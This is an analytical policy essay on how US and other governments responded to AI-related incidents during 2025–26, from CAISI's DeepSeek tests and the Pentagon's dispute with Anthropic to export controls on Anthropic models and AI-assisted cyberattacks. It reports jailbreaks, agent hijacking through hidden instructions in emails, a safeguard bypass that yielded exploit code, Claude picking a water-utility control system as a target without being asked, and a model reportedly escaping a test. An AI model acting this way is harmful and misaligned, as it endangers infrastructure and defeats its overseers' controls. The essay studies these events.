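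The security results were worse. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

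The results don't support all the conclusions officials drew from them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested only one foreign company. A French or Canadian model might have done as well as the American ones, and a model from an American start-up might have done as badly as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's repetition of party narratives is the only finding with an obvious link to China's government, because Chinese law requires AI services to follow the party's line on sensitive subjects.

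CAISI's tests also provide little evidence about the app that governments had banned. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the evaluators ran the models from their weights instead of using the companies' online services. A model that runs on the user's own computers doesn't need to send anything to China, and DeepSeek can't change it afterwards. But the app sends its users' conversations to a Chinese company, however well the model resists jailbreaks.

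If the danger explanation is right, a model that trails its American competitors at hacking should worry officials less than those competitors do. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That growing exposure can explain why officials cared about DeepSeek at all, but not why they cared about it more than they cared about ChatGPT, which had far more users.

### The same flaw in an American model

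Data leaks offer the closest comparison. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of its subscribers. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, later asked OpenAI about the leak as part of a wider inquiry, but no prominent figure called it a threat from a rival country.

Italy's data protection authority treated the two companies much more alike. It blocked ChatGPT within two weeks of the leak and let it return about a month later, after OpenAI had made changes. It blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company failed to satisfy the authority about its handling of personal data. Both products were foreign to Italy, one from an allied country and the other from China, and the authority applied the same privacy law to both. This suggests that the response depends on which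 institution is in charge as well as on where the product comes from. A company can change how it handles data, which is what a privacy regulator examines, but it can't change its country of origin.

American products are sometimes banned from government devices too. In March 2024 the House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because it might send House data to cloud services the House had not approved. In practice, the restriction was very similar to those on DeepSeek, but it came without talk of an adversary.

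Responses to weak safeguards in foreign and American models are harder to compare. NIST describes agent hijacking as a growing risk for AI agents in general. In January 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that newly designed attacks raised the hijacking success rate from 11% to 81%. The institute presented this as a lesson in how to test agents properly, and no cabinet secretary used it to warn against American AI. However, the administration had changed by the time of the DeepSeek evaluation, and in that evaluation the DeepSeek models did worse than American ones on the same tests. The results partly justified the different treatment, but they were not the source of the language about adversaries.

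### Open-weight models in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the argument had moved from DeepSeek's app to Chinese open-weight models generally, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, which reportedly escaped from a test after the debate had begun. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reports that in July an unnamed senior official did not rule out executive action to address concerns related to China. American developers of open models had a commercial interest in the outcome, and one of them, Reflection AI, had recently pitched the administration a new framework for open models.

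Some of the usual concerns about foreign technology don't apply to open-weight models. If an American bank downloads a Chinese model, the developer can't read the bank's data through it or force an update on it. But the bank may still come to depend on future versions, and the model may behave harmfully in ways nobody has noticed. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 more often wrote code with serious flaws when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an unintended effect of training than sabotage. A customer would want to know about the flaws in either case, and would have to test the model to find them, because the developer's nationality wouldn't reveal them.

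The available tools are also poorly suited to foreign open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List could make it harder for the company to get American technology for its next model, but copies of Kimi K3 already on American computers would keep working.

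According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), Washington had not, as of mid-October, put Chinese open-weight developers on the list over the alleged copying of American models. It was relying more on procurement bans and support for American open models, while companies such as Anthropic added technical defences. On October 21, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

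The public seems to share the preference for friendly suppliers. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, drew on a survey experiment in Britain, which has had to choose between American and Chinese technology. He argues that people follow "friendshoring logics" when they decide which technologies to buy, favouring products from friendly countries. This supports the perpetrator explanation, although people choose suppliers more calmly than they react to incidents. Such preferences can weaken. The Pew Research Center found that support among Americans for banning TikTok fell from 50% in March 2023 to 34% two years later, while the app was still Chinese-owned.

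### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government can treat a company's technology as a security threat even when the company is American. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company. The label is typically reserved for companies from countries that the United States views as adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

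The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wanted the company to accept "all lawful uses". When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

Claude had caused no damage, and the nearest thing to an incident was an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this with press reports about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. His case was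 that Anthropic could change a product the military had come to depend on. The case against foreign suppliers is essentially the same, except that it also involves a foreign government.

Hegseth relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
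|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the government, September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

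Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. Michael had warned of "backdoors", but Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government then argued instead that a future version might be poisoned. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only the claim that officials could not trust the company.

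Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive areas. Michael had also written the risk assessment, although the Pentagon's rules gave that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

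In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In one case that Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Katsas held that manipulating a product does not require a bad motive. He also reasoned that Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models did not settle the matter, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would shape each of them.

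In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the same law as aimed at deceptive acts of subversion by "nefarious actors", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's terms and risking the label. Frazier also argues, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), that Congress had different threats in mind when it passed the law.

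Katsas was right that a buyer has reason to care about the next version, and the Pentagon's testing before use may not catch everything. But that is mainly a reason to find another supplier, which nobody disputed the Pentagon could do. The designation went further by keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. The government's behaviour towards Anthropic in the following weeks makes it hard to believe that fear of sabotage was the main reason for the designation.

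The appeals judges were also reluctant to second-guess a national-security claim. When they refused in April to suspend the designation, they weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's access to AI during a conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would.

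By the four markers, this was security treatment. A military department led the response, used an exceptional power and spoke of a threat, though it accused no foreign government. The danger explanation fits poorly, because of the concession that Claude was as safe as its competitors. The perpetrator explanation fits better if a domestic company can count as an enemy. Michael called Anthropic "a hostile party", and Hegseth promised "a better and more patriotic service". But if the explanation covers any company that officials are in a dispute with, it can't predict much unless someone can say beforehand which companies those will be.

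A Japanese or German ministry that depends on an American model could draw a different lesson from the dispute, which is that Washington may try to compel an American AI company. Before the designation, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Government compulsion is the first risk American officials warn about when an AI company is Chinese.

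## Dangerous cyber capabilities in a domestic model

Three months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department put export controls on the company's two newest models. Officials worried about what the models could do if someone got past their safeguards. The models were American, nobody had used them in an attack, and no one had been harmed. A strong response to such a case is good evidence for the danger explanation.

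### Mythos Preview and the executive order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In tests the model found thousands of zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar models. The project later grew to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, Defense One (2026) reports.

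American intelligence agencies took part in the tests. On June 11, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. The NSA had used Mythos to probe its own networks, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains, but social media users presented the remark as news that an AI had hacked the agency.

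Even Warner's version may be too strong. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official says that the model identified vulnerabilities within hours, but not necessarily that it could exploit them in that time. Finding a vulnerability is much less than breaking into a system. The only public evidence for either version is one person's account.

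According to the website Virtual Uncle, Warner used the episode to argue for mandatory independent testing of the most capable models. The site quotes him as saying "thank God it was Anthropic", by which he presumably meant that another developer might have been less careful.

President Trump had already given the NSA a large part in testing advanced models, but had not made the tests compulsory. His June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026), tells the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose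 those partners.

The order says it does not authorize any mandatory licence for new models, so a developer can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this as a possible gap, and also warns that details of many companies' models held in federal systems could attract attackers. The order refers to "adversaries" but names no foreign state.

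### The export controls of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

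Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

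Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order only denied foreign spies capabilities they could get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity experts and executives also asked the government to lift the order, writing that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

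The reported bypass revealed little, but it could still have given officials reason to fear that someone would find a more serious one, since only Fable's safeguards kept the abilities of Mythos from the public.

### Why a tool aimed at foreigners

The simplest explanation for using an export control is that it was the quickest legal power available. The executive order had not created a power to stop a release, and Congress had not passed a law to do so. Under export law, the Commerce Department can tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence. It has often done so for chips and chip-making equipment going to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

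Export law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an export rule could affect Anthropic's own offices.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the other concerned the risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The case therefore involved a rival state as a possible user of the model, but nobody accused it of having done anything.

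Mayer Brown thought this risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department had also advised companies for years that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department control such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

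The order was a poor defence against hackers because it did not formally apply to American criminals, who could have used the bypass as easily as Russian spies. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the leading testers of advanced models, was covered by the order and lost access to Mythos. Defense One reports, citing an official, that the NSA's testing teams also lost access because they had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing.

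Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable's users regained access the next day. Anthropic had repaired its product by then, but foreign intelligence services were no less of a threat, which suggests that officials had worried more about the flaw than about those services.

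### The request to stop research on code-breaking

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve, so an AI model that is good at mathematics might undermine it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. Later that year it became clear that Anthropic and OpenAI had also separately found weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on.

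The NSA asked the companies to pause this research some time before the request became public in December. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused. One says that Anthropic has been waiting since October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) is less sure that every company complied.

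The NSA was also considering stricter rules, according to the Reuters sources. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would get the first look at any significant finding. It was unclear whether the rules would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which cover newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings promptly, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. The statement did not mention a pause, and it cited the argument that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

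The argument comes from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should coordinate with security agencies and take care over what they disclose. But she separates caution about disclosure from slowing the research itself. People can trust an encryption method only because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so less research leaves less reason for trust. She also doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a handful of companies. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.)

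How much a pause achieves depends largely on how far behind everyone else is. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause would mostly give up the time that defenders need. The best argument for a pause is probably that it would leave less research to steal. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. That is a good reason to make the companies improve their security, and perhaps to pause until they have.

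### Danger, or an agency with the right skills

These cases drew the strongest security response of any AI incident so far. Although the models had harmed nobody, intelligence officials asked companies to stop doing mathematics, and a department used an export power in an unprecedented way. This response contradicts the perpetrator explanation, which predicted that officials would stay calm as long as a friendly owner held the dangerous capability.

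The Trump administration was worried about OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, which hostility to Anthropic can't explain. Officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and Google later paused its cryptography research. Just Security mentions speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Hostility may explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request.

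The three sets of cryptographic findings from 2026 also support the danger explanation. They were similar discoveries made with similar tools but differed in what they put at risk.

| Finding | What it threatened | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES (July) | Nothing in use | Anthropic published it |
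| Attack on some lattice-based encryption (November) | Nothing in use, unless someone builds an astronomically powerful quantum computer | Anthropic published it |
| Undisclosed weaknesses (announced in December) | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The companies told the government and kept the methods secret |

Public access seems to have mattered in June as well. The government did not restrict Mythos Preview in April, when only selected organizations could use it. It acted three days after the public gained access to a safeguarded model with the same kind of abilities.

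Another explanation is that hacking and code-breaking are dangers security agencies already know how to handle. The NSA has broken codes for decades, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for these abilities. The Commerce Department already had a procedure for sending private letters about exports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest in it. American officials tried and failed to control encryption programs in the 1990s, long before AI could attack them.

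The executive order fits this explanation well because hacking ability is its only test of whether a model needs attention. The order would not cover a model that could manipulate financial markets but couldn't hack, however dangerous it was.

But the same agencies existed in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and they had no visible control of that case. A suitable agency is evidently not enough to bring security treatment. Danger probably better explains why officials acted at all, while the existing agencies and powers explain why they could act so quickly and why they treated a problem with an American company's safeguards as an export issue. To separate the two explanations, we would need a case involving an equally dangerous capability in a field where no security agency has much expertise.

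### Improvised and secret control

Anthropic complied with the June order but objected to how the government had reached it. The company supports letting the government block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but in this case it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a minor hole in its safeguards, developers would have to stop releasing models almost entirely.

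Just Security similarly complained that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, so other developers could not tell whether their own models might be next. It warned that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have no option except to issue more private, one-off orders.

Other parts of the system were also becoming less open. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing body, had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so any ban was not complete. VandeHei says the NSA's reviews of unreleased models resemble "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, the executive order's voluntary system is much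 less voluntary in practice.

VandeHei nevertheless thinks the government's handling of the encryption findings was smart and proactive. Keeping those findings secret is easy to defend, because publishing a weakness would endanger everyone who still depends on the old encryption. The case for keeping the rules for delaying a model secret is much weaker. Officials may need to hide the test questions, but they could still publish which kinds of ability will delay a model, who decides and how a company can appeal.

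## Attacks on government and critical infrastructure

Nobody had used Claude Fable 5 in an attack when the Commerce Department restricted it. When an attack does have victims, who they are may also affect whether officials treat it as a national-security matter. In the cyberterrorism survey, people were less likely to call an attack cyberterrorism when the target was a shopping mall than when it was a military facility. To measure how much the victim matters, we would have to compare attacks by similar culprits on different victims. There are too few AI incidents for that, but older cyberattacks allow some fairly good comparisons.

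### Six older cyberattacks

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources office, and CISA is the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency.

| Incident | Harm | Who led | Powers used | Time to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 (North Korea) | Thousands of computers wiped, private emails and staff data published | FBI | Sanctions | Public accusation after 25 days, sanctions after 39 |
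| OPM, 2015 (China suspected) | Theft of records on about 22 million people | OPM, with the FBI and Homeland Security | Nothing exceptional | Public disclosure about seven weeks after discovery, no sanctions |
| SolarWinds, 2020 (Russia) | Spying on nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office | Emergency order to disconnect the software, sanctions, expulsion of diplomats | Order on the day of disclosure, sanctions after four months |
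| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 (criminals) | Main fuel pipeline to the East Coast out of service for five days | Energy Department | Transport emergency, binding orders to pipeline companies | Emergency after two days, orders after three weeks |
| Volt Typhoon, 2023 (China) | Hidden access to infrastructure networks, no known disruption | CISA, FBI and NSA | Court warrants to delete malicious software from private routers | Warning on the day of disclosure, deletion about seven months later |
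| Change Healthcare, 2024 (criminals) | Medical payments disrupted for weeks, data on about 190 million people stolen | Health department | Advance payments to hospitals and doctors, privacy investigation | First relief after 13 days |

The attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare are the most similar pair. Both were carried out by Russian-speaking criminals who demanded a ransom, and both companies paid. The attack on Change Healthcare affected more people for longer, and about three quarters of the hospitals that answered an industry survey reported direct effects on patient care. Yet it was the pipeline attack that became an issue between the United States and Russia within days. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with criminals on its territory. At their meeting the following month,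 he gave President Putin a list of sixteen sectors that hackers should not attack.

Fuel and health care were both on that list, so the victim's official status can't explain the difference. Empty petrol stations are much easier to notice than unpaid medical bills, and the Transportation Security Administration could already give pipeline companies binding orders. The health department had no similar emergency power over a payment processor. Biden also had little to gain by complaining to Putin in 2024, when the war in Ukraine had ended most cooperation between their governments.

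The different responses to the OPM and SolarWinds breaches are harder to explain by who the victim was, because foreign spies broke into the federal government both times. The OPM files included background checks, which record officials' debts, drug use and foreign contacts. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but the Obama administration never formally accused it. The administration was negotiating with China over commercial hacking at the time, and reportedly feared that an accusation would reveal how American intelligence worked. Biden had fewer reasons to hold back over SolarWinds, and his sanctions also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election. A government may therefore decide that publicly blaming even a rival would do too much harm.

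An attack on a private company with no role in national defence can be framed as a national-security matter, as the Sony Pictures hack was. The hackers wanted to stop the release of a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, and they threatened cinemas that showed it. President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war, but he blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions.

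Volt Typhoon's choice of victims was evidence of what the hackers wanted. A spy can learn very little from the controls of a water plant. American agencies concluded in February 2024 that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis. If it had broken into universities instead, officials would probably have suspected ordinary spying.

### Rules that favour some victims

A 2013 presidential directive divided critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors and made at least one federal agency responsible for each. The list is a better guide to who should respond to an attack than to how serious the attack is. The commercial facilities sector includes hotels, casinos and film studios, so the list covered Sony Pictures as well as the power grid. Officials can also extend the list, as they did in January 2017 when they added election systems after Russian interference.

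A government can declare an emergency over cyberattacks to act against the attackers, or only to limit the disruption. In April 2015 Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which lets the Treasury freeze the assets of people abroad who seriously harm critical infrastructure by hacking. They don't need ties to a government, but the Treasury needs to know who they are. The emergency declared after the Colonial attack let truck drivers work longer hours to deliver more fuel.

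Reporting duties affect whether officials hear about an attack. Federal agencies must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days. A 2022 law gives companies in critical sectors 72 hours to report a serious incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, but these deadlines take effect only after CISA issues detailed rules. CISA had not issued them by March 2026, when an alert still only "encouraged" water systems to report suspicious activity, according to Virginia Department of Health's *Alert from EPA U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity* (2026).

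Governments also distinguish espionage from attack. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, but it prohibits the use of force and allows self-defence against an armed attack. Clapper told Congress that the OPM theft was not an attack, because the hackers had not destroyed or altered any data. He also pointed out that the United States collects intelligence in the same way, which gives it good reason to keep the distinction.

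These rules protect American interests. A foreign tax office isn't in one of the listed critical sectors and has no duty to report an attack to CISA. An American official who ignores such an attack breaks no rule.

### The Mexican breaches

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, uncovered the AI-assisted break-ins at nine Mexican government agencies in the winter of 2025–26. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that figure can't be a count of living victims. The attacker also took voter records, civil registry files and government employees' login details. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* also lists records of domestic violence victims.

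Gambit did not believe the attacker had ties to a foreign government. Claims Journal describes a single hacker, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group.

One of the victims was a water utility in the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine that part of the campaign. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker broke into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to gather information. Without being asked to look for industrial controls, Claude identified a system connected to them, classified it as an important target and tried to get in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls.

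This was misuse, but the model helped choose the victim. A thief looking for data came close to attacking a city's water supply without having planned to. If that happens often, the target will be a less reliable clue to the attacker's intentions than it was for Volt Typhoon. Officials might blame a hostile state for an attack on a water plant when an AI model had suggested the target to a criminal.

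Dragos reported that the methods were well known and that it had not seen AI give attackers any new ability to damage industrial equipment. Claude reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed. Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) used the military word "strike" for an intrusion that had not affected the water supply.

### Washington's silence

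No American agency or committee seems to have responded publicly to the breaches in any substantial way. WaterISAC, an industry body that shares security information among American water utilities, did send its members a useful alert, *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a day after Dragos published its findings.

The House Committee on Homeland Security wanted a hearing on the Chinese campaign because it showed what state-sponsored hackers could do with commercial American AI. By the same reasoning, the Mexican case should have worried the committee more, since someone used American models to break into nine government agencies, apparently without a state's help.

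But the Chinese case was more useful to the House Committee on Homeland Security, whose *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used it to promote a bill for a task force on hackers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A theft in Mexico by an unknown hacker would have been a poor argument for that bill. Gambit also had much less authority than Anthropic, since it launched publicly, with $61 million in funding, on the day it published its findings.

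The victims' nationality can't fully explain this, because the United States has responded to attacks on other foreign governments. In April 2022, Conti, a Russian-speaking gang, disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information about the gang's leaders, and the United States later gave Costa Rica $25 million for its cyber defences. That July, Iranian hackers disrupted government services in Albania, a NATO ally, and the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry within two months.

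Costa Rica and Albania publicly said they had been attacked, and people in both countries lost access to public services. The US government also knew whom to pursue. In Mexico, services kept running, two of the supposed victims denied the breach, and nobody had identified the attacker. Foreign victims probably have to publicize an attack more than American ones do to get the US government's attention, and Mexico did very little to publicize this one.

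American water utilities provide another comparison. On April 7, 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) joined the FBI, CISA and the NSA in warning of an urgent threat from hackers linked to Iran, who had in some cases disrupted equipment at American organizations (EPA, 2026). The victims were American, the attackers had ties to a hostile government and some of the equipment had stopped working, so we can't tell from this case which of these mattered most to the agencies' response.

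The warning was still only advice. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* describes CISA's response to a later wave of attacks as a short list of basic fixes. That limited response to attacks on more than a hundred American utilities makes it less surprising that one Mexican utility received nothing.

### Mexico's response

Mexican officials mostly denied the breaches or said little about them. Claims Journal reports that the national electoral institute had found no unauthorized access, and that the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected. But according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the attacker had taken control of the infrastructure that runs Jalisco's computer systems. The national digital agency would not discuss the breaches but called cybersecurity a priority, and the tax authority did not immediately comment.

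Both sides had reasons to distort their accounts. Gambit was looking for customers, and the agencies were responsible for protecting the data. But Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts involved in the campaign, and Dragos separately examined more than 350 files from the water utility, so it is hard to believe that nothing happened.

By denying the breaches, officials gave up the chance to present them as a threat to the nation. Costa Rica's president, by contrast, declared a national emergency on his first day in office, three weeks after Conti's attack began. The country's customs system had stopped working, so he could hardly have denied the attack. A government has more choice about what to admit when records are stolen than when a public service stops.

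Mexico already had a national plan for cyber threats, including those from AI. Recorded Future's *Evaluating Mexico’s New Cybersecurity Plan* (2026) describes the plan, which the digital agency published on December 4, 2025, almost three months before Gambit made the breaches public. It names organized crime, geopolitical tension and emerging AI threats as the main dangers. The plan calls for a cybersecurity law and a national monitoring centre in 2026, followed by training for public officials and infrastructure operators.

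Mexico's plan resembles riskification more than securitization. It is meant to fix the weaknesses that let attackers in, puts a civilian agency in charge and includes little about how to deal with hostile states, although foreign spies have repeatedly broken into Mexican institutions. The government could have given the job to the army, navy or National Guard, which all have their own cybersecurity teams.

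Whether the plan will work is less certain. A senator from the ruling party introduced a cybersecurity bill in January 2026, but Congress had not voted on it by late June, and Recorded Future could not confirm progress on several other parts of the plan. Mexico has had many breaches, including a ransomware attack on its national water commission in 2023, and officials may have become used to them. When hackers claimed in 2024 to have stolen files from the presidency's legal office, President Claudia Sheinbaum told reporters that she would receive a report on the "supposed hacking" that day, according to ABC News' *Mexico's president says government is investigating reported ransomware hack*.

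### JadePuffer

The JadePuffer ransomware attack is a test case for whether an attack run by AI alarms officials when no state is known to be behind it. Sysdig described an AI agent that broke into a system, reached a database server and held the data for ransom. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* pointed out that the operation still needed human involvement, so "end to end" overstates the agent's independence. Governments seem to have said nothing publicly about the attack.

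On July 20, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a follow-up campaign with software built to destroy the files that make up AI models. A day later, OpenAI admitted that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, and officials turned their attention to that breach instead.

JadePuffer did not stop fuel deliveries or close a hospital, and its operator remains unknown. If the same agent had shut down the Colonial pipeline, Washington would probably have reacted as quickly as it did in 2021, because the powers it used then applied whether a person or a model carried out the attack. The follow-up campaign raises a different problem, because the list of critical sectors was drawn up when few people would have thought of an AI model as infrastructure. If ransomware destroyed a model that hospitals or banks relied on, officials might add AI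 developers to the list, as they added election systems in 2017.

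## Biological attacks and the response to them

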